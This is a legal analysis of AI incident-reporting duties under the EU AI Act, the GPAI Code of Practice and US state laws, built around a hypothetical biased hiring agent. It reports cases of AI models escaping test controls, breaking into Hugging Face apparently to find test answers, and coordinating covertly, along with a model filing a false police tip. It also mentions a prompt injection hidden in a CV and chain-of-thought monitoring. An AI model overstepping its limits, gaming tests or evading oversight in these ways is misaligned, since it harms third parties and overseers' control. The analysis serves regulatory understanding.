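The provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of each member state where it occurred, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. If the provider does not know exactly where the incident occurred, the Commission's draft uses the deployer's business location. If a hiring agent has disadvantaged applicants in five member states, its provider must therefore file five reports. A provider that also developed the agent's underlying model would normally file only one, because under the text of the Digital Omnibus published by the Council of the EU (2026), it reports to the AI Office, which informs the authority in the provider's own country.

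The provider must report a serious incident immediately after establishing a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident. The Act also sets final deadlines, which run from awareness of the incident.

| Type of incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious incident in general | 15 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

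A provider must report by day 15 even if it has not yet established the cause. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects that its system was the cause. The first report may be incomplete if the provider needs more time for the details, and Article 73 sets no deadline for the complete report.

The two-day limit could well apply to the hiring agent. One form of widespread infringement is a breach of EU law that harms the collective interests of individuals and that the same operator commits, with common features, in at least three member states at once. An agent that disadvantages older applicants in five countries for the same reason fits this quite closely. An authority might not accept fair recruitment as a collective interest, because the European Commission's examples are environmental protection, public health and the functioning of democratic institutions. But the draft describes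 a collective interest as one that a group of people shares, which is broad enough to include fair recruitment. The provider cannot settle the question within two days, so it should plan for the shorter limit.

A deployer, such as an employer, that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Under the draft, "immediately" means within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the provider's reporting duties pass to the deployer.

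Article 73 leaves unclear whether an employer's knowledge can start the provider's time limit for reporting. The limit runs from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident, but the article does not explain when the deployer's awareness applies. The draft mostly refers to the provider's awareness. If the employer's awareness also counts, an employer that took its full 24 hours to report the incident would leave the provider one day to meet a two-day limit. The contract should therefore give employers a phone number that someone answers at weekends.

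### Investigating without destroying the evidence

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system during the investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. In the European Commission's draft, such alterations include updating the software of the components involved, changing log files and overwriting training data.

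This is awkward for an agent with memory, because the agent alters itself. The hiring agent rewrites its notes every working day, the provider's software deletes old logs on a schedule, and the model's supplier may withdraw a version. Before doing anything else, the provider should copy all 40 memories, stop the automatic deletion and ask the supplier to keep the model version available.

Making these copies also removes most of the conflict with Article 20, which requires immediate correction. Once the copies exist, the provider can disable the ranking function without destroying evidence. The provider must inform the authorities before deleting faulty notes, but it does not have to wait for their permission.

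The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the public bodies that protect them, such as equality bodies. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) says these measures can include a recall or a ban on sales. The law firm puts the maximum fine for failing to report at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum under the Act is the lower of the two amounts.

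### The Commission's reading of "indirect"

Under the draft guidance's "but for" test, an incident causes a harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. This holds even if a human makes a decision between the system's output and the harm. In one of the draft's examples, a doctor relies on a system's incorrect analysis of a scan and harms a patient. In another, a recruitment system discards highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only those who remain.

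This reading is broad, but a narrower one would leave little to report. High-risk systems in hiring and credit usually advise a person who makes the final decision. If that person's approval broke the causal link, the human oversight the Act requires would also free providers from reporting.

The draft excludes harm that results from "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors" by users. The hiring agent's provider would have a weak argument if it used this provision to blame the recruiter who approved an exclusion filter after four seconds. Article 14 of the Act specifically mentions people's tendency to rely too much on a system's output and requires providers to design for it, so a provider can hardly call hasty approval unexpected.

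The "but for" test is easier to apply to a group than to a person. The provider's totals show how many older applicants lost a place on a shortlist, but not which ones. Comparing the agent with a frozen version of it can identify applicants who were probably affected, although some of the differences will be due to random variation. The group figures should be enough for discrimination, since courts commonly assess indirect discrimination by comparing groups.

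The draft offsets this broad view of causation by narrowing which infringements must be reported. Article 3(49) requires harm to health or property to be serious, but does not use the word for infringements of fundamental rights obligations. The European Commission would nevertheless count only infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale" (meaning the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights). It reasons that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that require no action. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) takes this to exclude one-off and minor problems.

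A limit like this is sensible, because without it a single unfair rejection could require a formal report. But the Act's definition contains no such limit, and a court could reject it. The draft also gives no figure for "large scale". Its recruitment example mentions ethnicity and gender but not age, though this omission should make no difference because the Charter prohibits discrimination on all three grounds.

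The Commission published a draft reporting form with the guidance. The form has five sections, including administrative information and data about the system, according to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*. Latham & Watkins call the form extensive and advise companies to keep their documentation up to date, since two days is too short to assemble it. For an agent, the provider should prepare a list of the current versions of the model, prompt, tools and memory rules for each employer.

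Article 73 required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September 2025, and the consultation closed on 7 November. It does not appear to have published a final version yet. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank that takes account of the Digital Omnibus, still lists the document as a draft. The Commission's draft is also unfinished, with a sentence on when to contact assessment bodies that stops at a colon, so it is likely to change.

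The Digital Omnibus did not amend Article 73. According to Latvijas Banka, the reporting duty starts when the high-risk rules do, which for hiring systems is 2 December 2027. This supports the earlier reading that Article 73 has no practical effect until then.

### Where agents strain the definition

The draft's recruitment examples describe systems that exclude people. The hiring agent may reduce older applicants' chances by a tenth without excluding anyone outright. No single recruiter would notice this, but over a year it would keep more than 4,000 older applicants off shortlists across the 40 employers.

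It is hard to say when these small losses become a serious incident, because they don't happen on a single date and the provider could describe each week's loss as minor. It is better to consider how many people the fault affects and how long it lasts. Otherwise, a provider could divide any large harm into pieces too small to report. A lasting two-point gap should count as a serious incident. A half-point gap, which makes about 20 people a week lose their place, is less clear. The provider should state in advance, in the monitoring plan, which results it will report, so that nobody has to invent a rule under pressure.

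Harm can also arise through another company's system. For example, the interview chatbot gives low scores for slow replies, which leads the hiring agent to rank older applicants lower. Under the "but for" test, both systems cause the harm, because neither would have produced it alone. If both are high-risk, both providers may have to report. But each system works as its provider intended, so each provider could deny that there was an incident or malfunction. The employer will probably see the combined effect first, and it should inform both providers.

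The cause may also lie partly in the model. Suppose a supplier's update makes the model slightly more responsive to hints about age, and the agent's notes contain many such hints. The agent's provider must still report the harm, because Article 73 concerns the system. Model suppliers can have separate duties. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that these duties covered the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models but may not cover future incidents.

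If ten hiring products use the same model, ten providers may each see a small problem and report it to different authorities. National authorities must immediately notify the Commission of every serious incident, so the Commission could connect the reports. This would be much easier if each provider gave the exact model version.

Near misses mostly fall outside Article 73. If the agent tries 30 times to filter applicants by graduation year and the software blocks every attempt, nobody suffers harm, so there is nothing to report. The Commission seeks to follow the incident definitions of the OECD, an international economic organisation, which classes an event that could cause harm as an "AI hazard" rather than an incident.

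There is a good argument for reporting some near misses. The draft's first stated aim is an early warning system, and 30 blocked attempts would be an earlier warning than a harmed applicant. EU aviation law already requires reports of events that could have endangered an aircraft. But agents produce far more blocked actions than aircraft produce near-collisions, and authorities could not read a report on each one. It would be more workable to require reports of repeated failures of the same kind, or of a failure that only one remaining safeguard stopped. In the meantime, the provider should record near misses and use them in its risk assessment.

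### Slow detection and the Philadelphia tip

The outer time limits for reporting start when the provider becomes aware of an incident, so a provider that checks less often has a later deadline. If it used only the four-week threshold, without the cumulative sum chart, it would find the half-point gap about seven months later. Roughly 600 more older applicants would miss a place on a shortlist because of the delay, but the provider could still meet the reporting deadline.

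Article 73 does not specify what a provider should have known, and the draft does not define awareness. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national data protection authorities, treats a company as aware of a data breach once it is reasonably certain that one has occurred. The Commission could adopt a similar test for AI. This would stop providers from waiting for complete certainty before reporting, but it would not help when nobody had looked for incidents.

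Article 72 is therefore the main protection against slow detection. A provider that checks a self-changing agent once a year is probably failing in its duty to monitor actively, even if it reports within two days of the annual check. To make such delays visible, the final form should record when the harm began as well as when the provider discovered it.

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was treated as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic disclosed in October that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use.

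No incident-reporting law seems to have required Anthropic to report the tip. Article 73 did not apply for three independent reasons: its practical start date for listed uses was more than a year away, the incident occurred outside the EU, and the tip led to none of the harms in the definition. The United States has no general federal duty to report AI incidents, and state laws on frontier models, covered in the next section, concern much more serious events. Criminal laws against false reports to the police generally apply only to a person who knows the report is false.

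Even if the same thing happened in Lyon in 2028 and the police arrested an innocent person, Article 73 might not apply. Annex III covers certain systems that law enforcement authorities use, or that others use on their behalf, and a general assistant that writes to the police on its own initiative is not obviously one of them. If Article 73 did apply, a provider that took two months to discover the tip would still have up to 15 days after that to report the incident.

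Authorities can also ask about incidents without waiting for a report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in autumn 2026. But an authority can only ask about an incident if it has some reason to suspect one, and a slow shift in shortlists gives it very little reason.

### Several clocks for one event

The age-bias case involves no leak or cyberattack, so it mainly concerns the AI Act. Other faults can trigger several reporting laws at once. For example, a bank's hiring agent might follow an instruction hidden in a CV and email 300 applicants' files to a stranger. The table shows the laws that could apply in that case.

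| Law | Who reports | What triggers the duty | First reports | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of the agent | Serious incident | Immediately; at most 15, 10 or 2 days after awareness | No fixed limit |
| GDPR | Employer, as controller of the data | Personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people's rights at risk | 72 hours after awareness | Further information in stages |
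| NIS2, the EU's network security directive | Companies in listed sectors, possibly both the bank and the provider | Significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours; notification in 72 hours | One month after the notification |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer of a digital product | Actively exploited vulnerability or severe security incident | Early warning in 24 hours; notification in 72 hours | 14 days after a fix for a vulnerability; one month after the notification for an incident |
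| DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance | Bank | Major incident affecting its information technology | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and at most 24 hours after awareness; update 72 hours after the first report | One month after the update |

Not every law will apply. The bank must decide whether the leak is "major" under DORA. The provider may come under NIS2 as a cloud service if it is large enough. The Cyber Resilience Act generally does not cover a purely online service, but it could cover a connector that the bank installs on its own servers. The Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026.

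Under the GDPR, the provider normally handles the data on behalf of the employer, here the bank, and must tell it about the leak without undue delay. The bank cannot assess the leak without the agent's log, so the provider should aim to send the basic facts within a few hours. Both companies can then use the same dated account in all their reports. Freshfields note that the Commission's draft form has a field for reports under other laws, which should help authorities recognise that the reports concern the same event.

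Article 73(9) reduces some of the overlap. If the provider of an Annex III system is subject to another EU law with equivalent reporting duties, then under the AI Act it has to report only infringements of fundamental rights obligations. The European Commission applies this to critical infrastructure and credit scoring, among other areas. The exemption depends on which laws bind the provider, so a bank's duties under DORA would not obviously exempt a software company that sells it a credit-scoring system. The exemption hardly matters for the hiring agent, since most of its serious incidents would concern fundamental rights.

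There is no single reporting point for all these laws. The Cyber Resilience Act has a common platform, but only for reports under that law. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a broader entry point, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, for reports under the GDPR, NIS2, DORA and some other laws, but not Article 73 of the AI Act. The proposal would also extend the GDPR's reporting deadline to 96 hours and require reports only for breaches likely to pose a high risk. The AI Act amendment of July 2026 is separate and did not create such an entry point. Until a provider confirms that the proposal has become law, it should prepare separate reports and meet the existing deadlines.

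### The hiring agent's age bias, day by day

Suppose employers in five member states use the hiring agent. In March 2028, the provider releases a version that gives more weight to the agent's notes about recruiters, some of which record a preference for "early-career candidates". The tests before release start with an empty memory, so they don't detect the effect of these notes.

| Date in 2028 | What happens | Effect on the duty to report |
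|---|---|---|
| 6 March | All 40 employers receive the new version | None |
| 20 March | The weekly log check finds a filter that excluded 179 applicants at employer 17; engineers block it and rank the applicants again | Probably none, as it concerns one vacancy; the provider records its reasons |
| 3 April | Four weeks of totals show that the agent shortlisted 18% of older applicants and 20% of the rest; the provider disables ranking, informs employers, copies all memories and stops deleting logs | The outer limits probably start to run |
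| 4 April | A frozen version shows no gap on the same applications, and analysts find notes about career stage in 31 memories | A causal link is now reasonably likely, so the provider must report immediately |
| 5 April | The provider sends an incomplete first report to five authorities and tells them that it will delete the notes | The report meets the two-day limit |
| 6 to 11 April | The provider deletes the notes, restores the earlier version, repeats its tests and lists the affected vacancies for each employer | The investigation and corrective action continue |
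| 12 April | The authorities have had the report for seven days | Deadline for their measures |
| 18 April | The provider sends a complete report with the cause and the estimated number of people affected | Day 15, a sensible target since the Act sets none |

By 3 April, about 320 fewer older applicants had reached a shortlist than would have with equal treatment. The gap is almost six times its usual random variation, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The provider does not yet know whether every employer has broken equality law, and finding out could take weeks. It should report anyway, since it can correct an incomplete report later.

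The plan should let the compliance officer send the first report without the sales department's approval. If the legal department waits for certainty, the provider could miss the deadline and also be fined. Some managers will disagree, because a report leads to official measures within a week and rejected applicants may try to use it as evidence in court.

The provider's case is weakest on the events of 20 March, when the engineers blocked the filter but nobody told the product manager about the note behind it. The monitoring plan requires a search of all employers' notes when one refers to a substitute for age. That search would have found the other memories two weeks earlier, when about 160 older applicants had lost a place, rather than 320. If an authority decided that the provider already knew of the incident on 20 March, the 15-day limit would have expired on 4 April, and the first report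 would be a day late.

The applicants whom the agent ranked too low may never find out, because Article 73 requires a report to the authorities but not to them. They therefore depend on employers to reopen the vacancies.

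## Duties of companies that supply the underlying model

The hiring agent's provider must report harm that its agent causes, even if the fault lies in a language model that another company built and controls. That company may also have monitoring duties under the AI Act. Those duties mainly concern disasters, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control, so the monitoring they require is unlikely to reveal why older applicants are missing from a shortlist.

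### Article 55

All providers of general-purpose AI models have some duties to document their models and inform the companies that build on them. The stricter duties in Article 55 of the EU AI Act apply only to models with systemic risk. This risk is specific to the most capable models, could significantly affect the EU market, and could spread through the products built on them. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can also designate models individually. The hiring agent could easily run on a smaller model that Article 55 does not cover.

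The provider of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, sale and use;
- keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, with possible corrective measures;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

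Article 55 requires some monitoring after release, because a provider can hardly assess the risks of a model's use without observing that use. It does not specify how much monitoring is needed, require a plan like the one in Article 72, or set a number of days for reports.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although the Commission could not impose fines until a year later. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) advises providers to check which of their models are covered, because providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

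### What the Code of Practice adds

Most of the detail is in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted and the AI Office published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) sets out what a provider of a model with systemic risk should do before and after release.

A company that signs this chapter must monitor its model after release to find out whether the risks it accepted are still acceptable. The code suggests methods such as collecting user feedback, paying people who find faults, checking public forums for signs of misuse, and analysing inputs and outputs in ways that protect privacy. A signatory that sells its own AI systems must also monitor the model inside them. The code doesn't require the same for other companies' products, so the supplier of the hiring agent's model has a firmer duty to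 monitor its own chatbot than to monitor the hiring agent.

Signatories must also give independent outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, to its chain of thought if it has one, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Testing that version shows what the model could do if somebody got around its safeguards. Signatories may not train their models on the evaluators' tests without permission, or take legal action against evaluators who follow the agreed rules. They don't have to give this access for a model that is similar to, or safer than, one they have already assessed. The code requires an "adequate" number of evaluators without giving a figure, so a company could try to satisfy it with very few.

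The provider records its tests, risks and safeguards in a model report. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the provider must give the AI Office this report before the model goes on the market. The provider must update the report if there are reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds, for example because the model has gained new tools, customers use it differently, or a serious incident or near miss has occurred. If a planned change to the model requires an updated report, the provider must finish the report before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must send an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

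Article 72 sets no such interval for high-risk systems. But a change that greatly affects the hiring agent may not require a new model report. If the supplier changes how its model summarises long documents, the agent may rank CVs differently even though the risk of a catastrophe stays the same.

The code also sets time limits for the first report of a serious incident, counted from when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement.

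| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Latest time for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The signatory must send an update at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a company can report similar incidents together if it meets the deadline for the earliest one, and must keep its records for at least five years. The Commission has published a form for these reports, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

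Article 73 has no equivalent to the five-day limit and does not list cybersecurity breaches as a separate type of incident. The code also calls for information about near misses, but only as part of a report on an actual incident. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* notes that the code's reporting criteria are unclear, which gives providers some discretion over what counts as serious.

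### The legal effect of signing

Article 55(2) of the EU AI Act lets a provider rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. The Act reserves the presumption of conformity for harmonised standards, although CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the code provides it too. The AI Office can therefore still ask whether a signatory follows the code and whether its measures are good enough.

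A company that does not sign the Code of Practice has the same duties under Article 55 and must show by other adequate means that it meets them. A signatory can expect fewer questions from the Commission, which must also take the signatory's commitments into account when setting a fine. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2025, while Meta refused.

Signing the code does not change the duties of companies that build on the model. The hiring agent's provider cannot satisfy Article 72 by choosing a supplier that has signed. Signing also does not clearly bring an unreleased model within the Act, which became important after the incidents of summer 2026.

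### Incident reports in California and New York

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature amended it in early 2026 to bring it much closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | EU: Article 55 and the code | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
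| Models covered | Systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ training calculations | Above 10²⁶ training calculations | Above 10²⁶ training calculations |
| Incidents to report | The harms in the table above | Death or injury from loss of control or from unauthorised access to the model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some forms of deception by the model | Largely the same as in California |
| Time limit | 2 to 15 days | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
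| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts New York's 72-hour deadline with the tiered deadlines of other frameworks. A short deadline is of little use, however, if hardly any events meet the definition. In California, a "catastrophic risk" means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Deception counts only if the model uses it to subvert its developer's controls, does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and thereby shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

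The hiring agent's age bias would fall far below these thresholds. California officials said that even OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reports, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The breach was serious, but nobody died or was injured.

New York's original text would have been a better fit for monitoring AI agents. It covered events in which a model acted autonomously without a user's request, or in which there was a critical failure of technical controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. By adopting California's definition, the legislature made the two states' rules consistent but gave up reports of the events most likely to give early warning.

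SB 53 also addresses unreleased models by requiring large developers to send summaries to the state, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries could reveal a weakness before an incident, although the developers write them themselves.

A federal law could override both states' laws. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, describes a bill called the FRONTIER Act that would displace state rules on transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315. According to the post, the bill does not tie this override to its new federal duties, so if a court struck down only those duties, developers might not have to report to anyone. The states' laws remain binding unless Congress passes such a bill or a court blocks them.

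### The breaches of summer 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is the company's account of the first major case. OpenAI was running internal tests of its models' ability to find security weaknesses, with reduced safeguards, when the models got around the controls that kept them off the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to look for test answers. An internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release did most of the damage, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

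Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also entered OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
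| 27 June | A security alert led staff to the message board; they let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security team opened an incident after an outage, made repairs and later let the tests resume |
| 10 to 13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the breach publicly |
| 19 to 21 July | A new alert led OpenAI to the cause; it informed Hugging Face and the public |
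| 26 August | OpenAI published its technical report |

OpenAI had therefore seen the first signs more than six weeks before the break-in. The leaders who handled the outage in early July did not know how much the agents had been communicating. As with the hiring agent's blocked filter, someone noticed the problem, but the information did not reach the people who could have recognised its importance.

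OpenAI also did not monitor the models' chains of thought in these tests, although it already used software to do so for many models in training and for most of its internal coding agents. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but this is probably somewhat optimistic because the company improved its monitoring methods after studying the incident. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

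Other companies besides OpenAI had this problem. In the following weeks, Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing, and Meta reported that its models had hacked real systems. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed a similar case in September, in which a Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a security test.

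It is unclear when OpenAI's time to report began. If it began on 20 July, when the company linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach, the code's five-day limit expired on 25 July. But agents had already gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal services in late June. If that was a serious cybersecurity breach, and the alert of 27 June made the company aware of it, the first report was due on 2 July, eight days before agents began to break into Hugging Face. The code does not clearly settle whether a breach of the developer's own systems counts.

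### The first enforcement test

The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August, less than two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. The Next Web reported that the responsible unit had 36 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three powers, in increasing order of strength. The office can request documents and information, and it can evaluate a model itself. The Commission can also require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market.

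When the European Commission evaluates a model, its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) lets it demand access to the source code, the weights (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour) and the computers that run the model. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would trace the Commission's tests. This would make it harder for the provider to learn what the tests contain and prepare the model for them.

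On 29 August the European Commission confirmed that it had sent its first requests for information. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* says they cover protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators, the company's response to the evaluators' recommendations, and monitoring after release. The Commission says its Scientific Panel of independent experts held a special meeting on 9 October on incidents in which developers lost control of models.

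Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported five days later that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had already supplied documents voluntarily. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Uuk adds that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, how they affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices.

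Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic immediately responded to Bloomberg's questions.

The Commission can open proceedings without having found an infringement. Before fining a company, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written response. In urgent cases, it can order temporary measures, such as keeping a model off the market, even before it opens proceedings.

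Fines for the breaches themselves would be open to challenge because of when the breaches took place. OpenAI's was in July, when Article 55 already applied but the provision on fines did not. The Commission would have a stronger case if it examined how the companies have assessed risks and contained their models since 2 August. Its questions about changed practices fit that approach.

### Whether the Act covers models in testing

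The companies' strongest potential defence is that the Act does not cover this kind of work. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, reads these provisions alongside the definition of a provider as someone who places a model on the market, and concludes that the Act leaves a gap when a dangerous model stays inside the company. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) raises the same doubt about the research model that did most of the damage.

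There are several replies to this defence, and they vary in strength.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat everything a provider develops from the same large initial training run as one model. If OpenAI's research model came from the same run as a product on the EU market, the company could not easily call it a separate, unreleased model. OpenAI has disclosed only that the research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so outsiders cannot tell whether it shares a training run with a product on the market.

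*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that models a company never releases may still fall under the Act. Recital 97 supports this to some extent. It exempts a company from the duties for its own model only if the use is purely internal, is not essential to a product or service for others, and does not affect people's rights. A model that writes the code for a commercial product might fail this test. A model used only for experiments would probably pass, unless it obtained someone's private data.

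The Act's exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but this is a weak argument against exempting models that escaped a laboratory and attacked a real company. The Act defines such testing as a deliberate, temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, which does not describe an escape.

The most promising reply relies on the other models with systemic risk that both companies sell, so it does not depend on the status of the research model. Article 55 requires the companies to assess risks from those models' development as well as their use. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The companies could answer that this duty covers only the development of models they sell, not every experiment. The argument for applying Article 55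 is therefore stronger where a model on the market took part in the breach.

Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Herbosch serves in a personal capacity on the Scientific Panel that advises the AI Office. Their conclusion is plausible. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the breach, and if it was already on the EU market, OpenAI had to report serious incidents involving it, whatever the status of the research model. A future incident might involve only an unreleased model, and this basis for requiring a report would then not apply.

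Under the Act, an incident is serious only if it leads to one of four outcomes, and a break-in is not one of them. The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face, which might have infringed rules that protect fundamental rights, and that would count. If a model broke into a company without taking or damaging anything, the definition might not cover it. The code's five-day limit for reporting cybersecurity breaches suggests that the model's provider should still report it, but the code is voluntary.

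OpenAI did notify the EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, as GovAI notes, so the dispute about its duty to report had no practical effect in that case. Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies currently decide how, when and what to report. A company with a stronger motive to conceal an incident could use the same definitions to justify not reporting it.

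An exemption for research is useful because developers need to test models without their usual safeguards to find out what the models can do, and a full set of legal duties for every prototype would discourage such tests. But Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's research. Legislators should add a duty to report any test that reaches another company's systems, which would place little burden on laboratories that contain their models properly.

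GovAI recommends going further by requiring developers to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use, and by having the most serious incidents investigated independently. It also recommends specifying which data developers must preserve, and trying out protections from some penalties for companies that report early and honestly. Without such protections, a company that expects a large fine for admitting a near miss has a reason not to look for one.

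### What the hiring agent's provider can learn

Companies that build on a model receive little of this information. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists documentation for these companies separately from the monitoring and reporting of serious incidents, and they receive only the documentation. The table shows what the hiring agent's provider can expect to find out.

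| What the provider wants to know | Whether it can find out |
|---|---|
| What the model can do and where its limits are | Yes, from documentation that the supplier must provide |
| Whether a new version is coming | Only reliably if the contract requires notice |
| Whether other hiring products have found age bias | Usually not, unless the supplier has looked and agrees to share the result |
| Whether the model has broken out of a test | Only if the supplier, a victim, a researcher or an authority discloses it |
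| What the supplier told the AI Office | Generally not, because the Act protects confidential information; the supplier may publish a summary |

A supplier that has signed the code's transparency chapter should normally answer a request for further information within 14 days. That is useful before a planned update, but too slow if the hiring agent's provider has to report an incident within two days.

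Even full access to the supplier's monitoring might not help with age bias. The code requires every signatory to examine four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A signatory must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but a two-point gap in one company's shortlists is unlikely to qualify. The absence of reported incidents is therefore not evidence that the supplier's model treats older applicants fairly.

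The Hugging Face case also shows that a model's behaviour depends on the software around it. In a later test, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls. The hiring agent has its own instructions and controls, so its provider cannot assume that the supplier's safety results for a chatbot apply to the agent. The provider should ask the supplier which protections are part of the model and which are part of the chatbot.

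A supplier that does not keep the hiring agent's prompts and answers for privacy reasons cannot search them for faults, so it depends on the provider to report any. The code expects suppliers that sign it to tell providers how to report incidents, so the provider should include the supplier's reporting contact in its monitoring plan.

When a supplier discloses an incident, the hiring agent's provider should ask whether it involved the model version the provider uses, or another version from the same training run. The provider should also ask whether the supplier has changed the model in response, because new safety training could alter the agent's rankings. In the meantime, it can repeat its own tests and check that the agent still connects only to approved services.

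If the supplier refuses to provide information that the Act requires, Article 89(2) allows a provider that builds on the supplier's general-purpose model to complain to the AI Office. Before closing any proceedings it opens because of the complaint, the Commission must let the provider explain its position. A small company may hesitate to complain about a supplier it cannot easily replace, which is another reason to have a second model assessed and ready.

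## Added duties in medicine, road vehicles and finance

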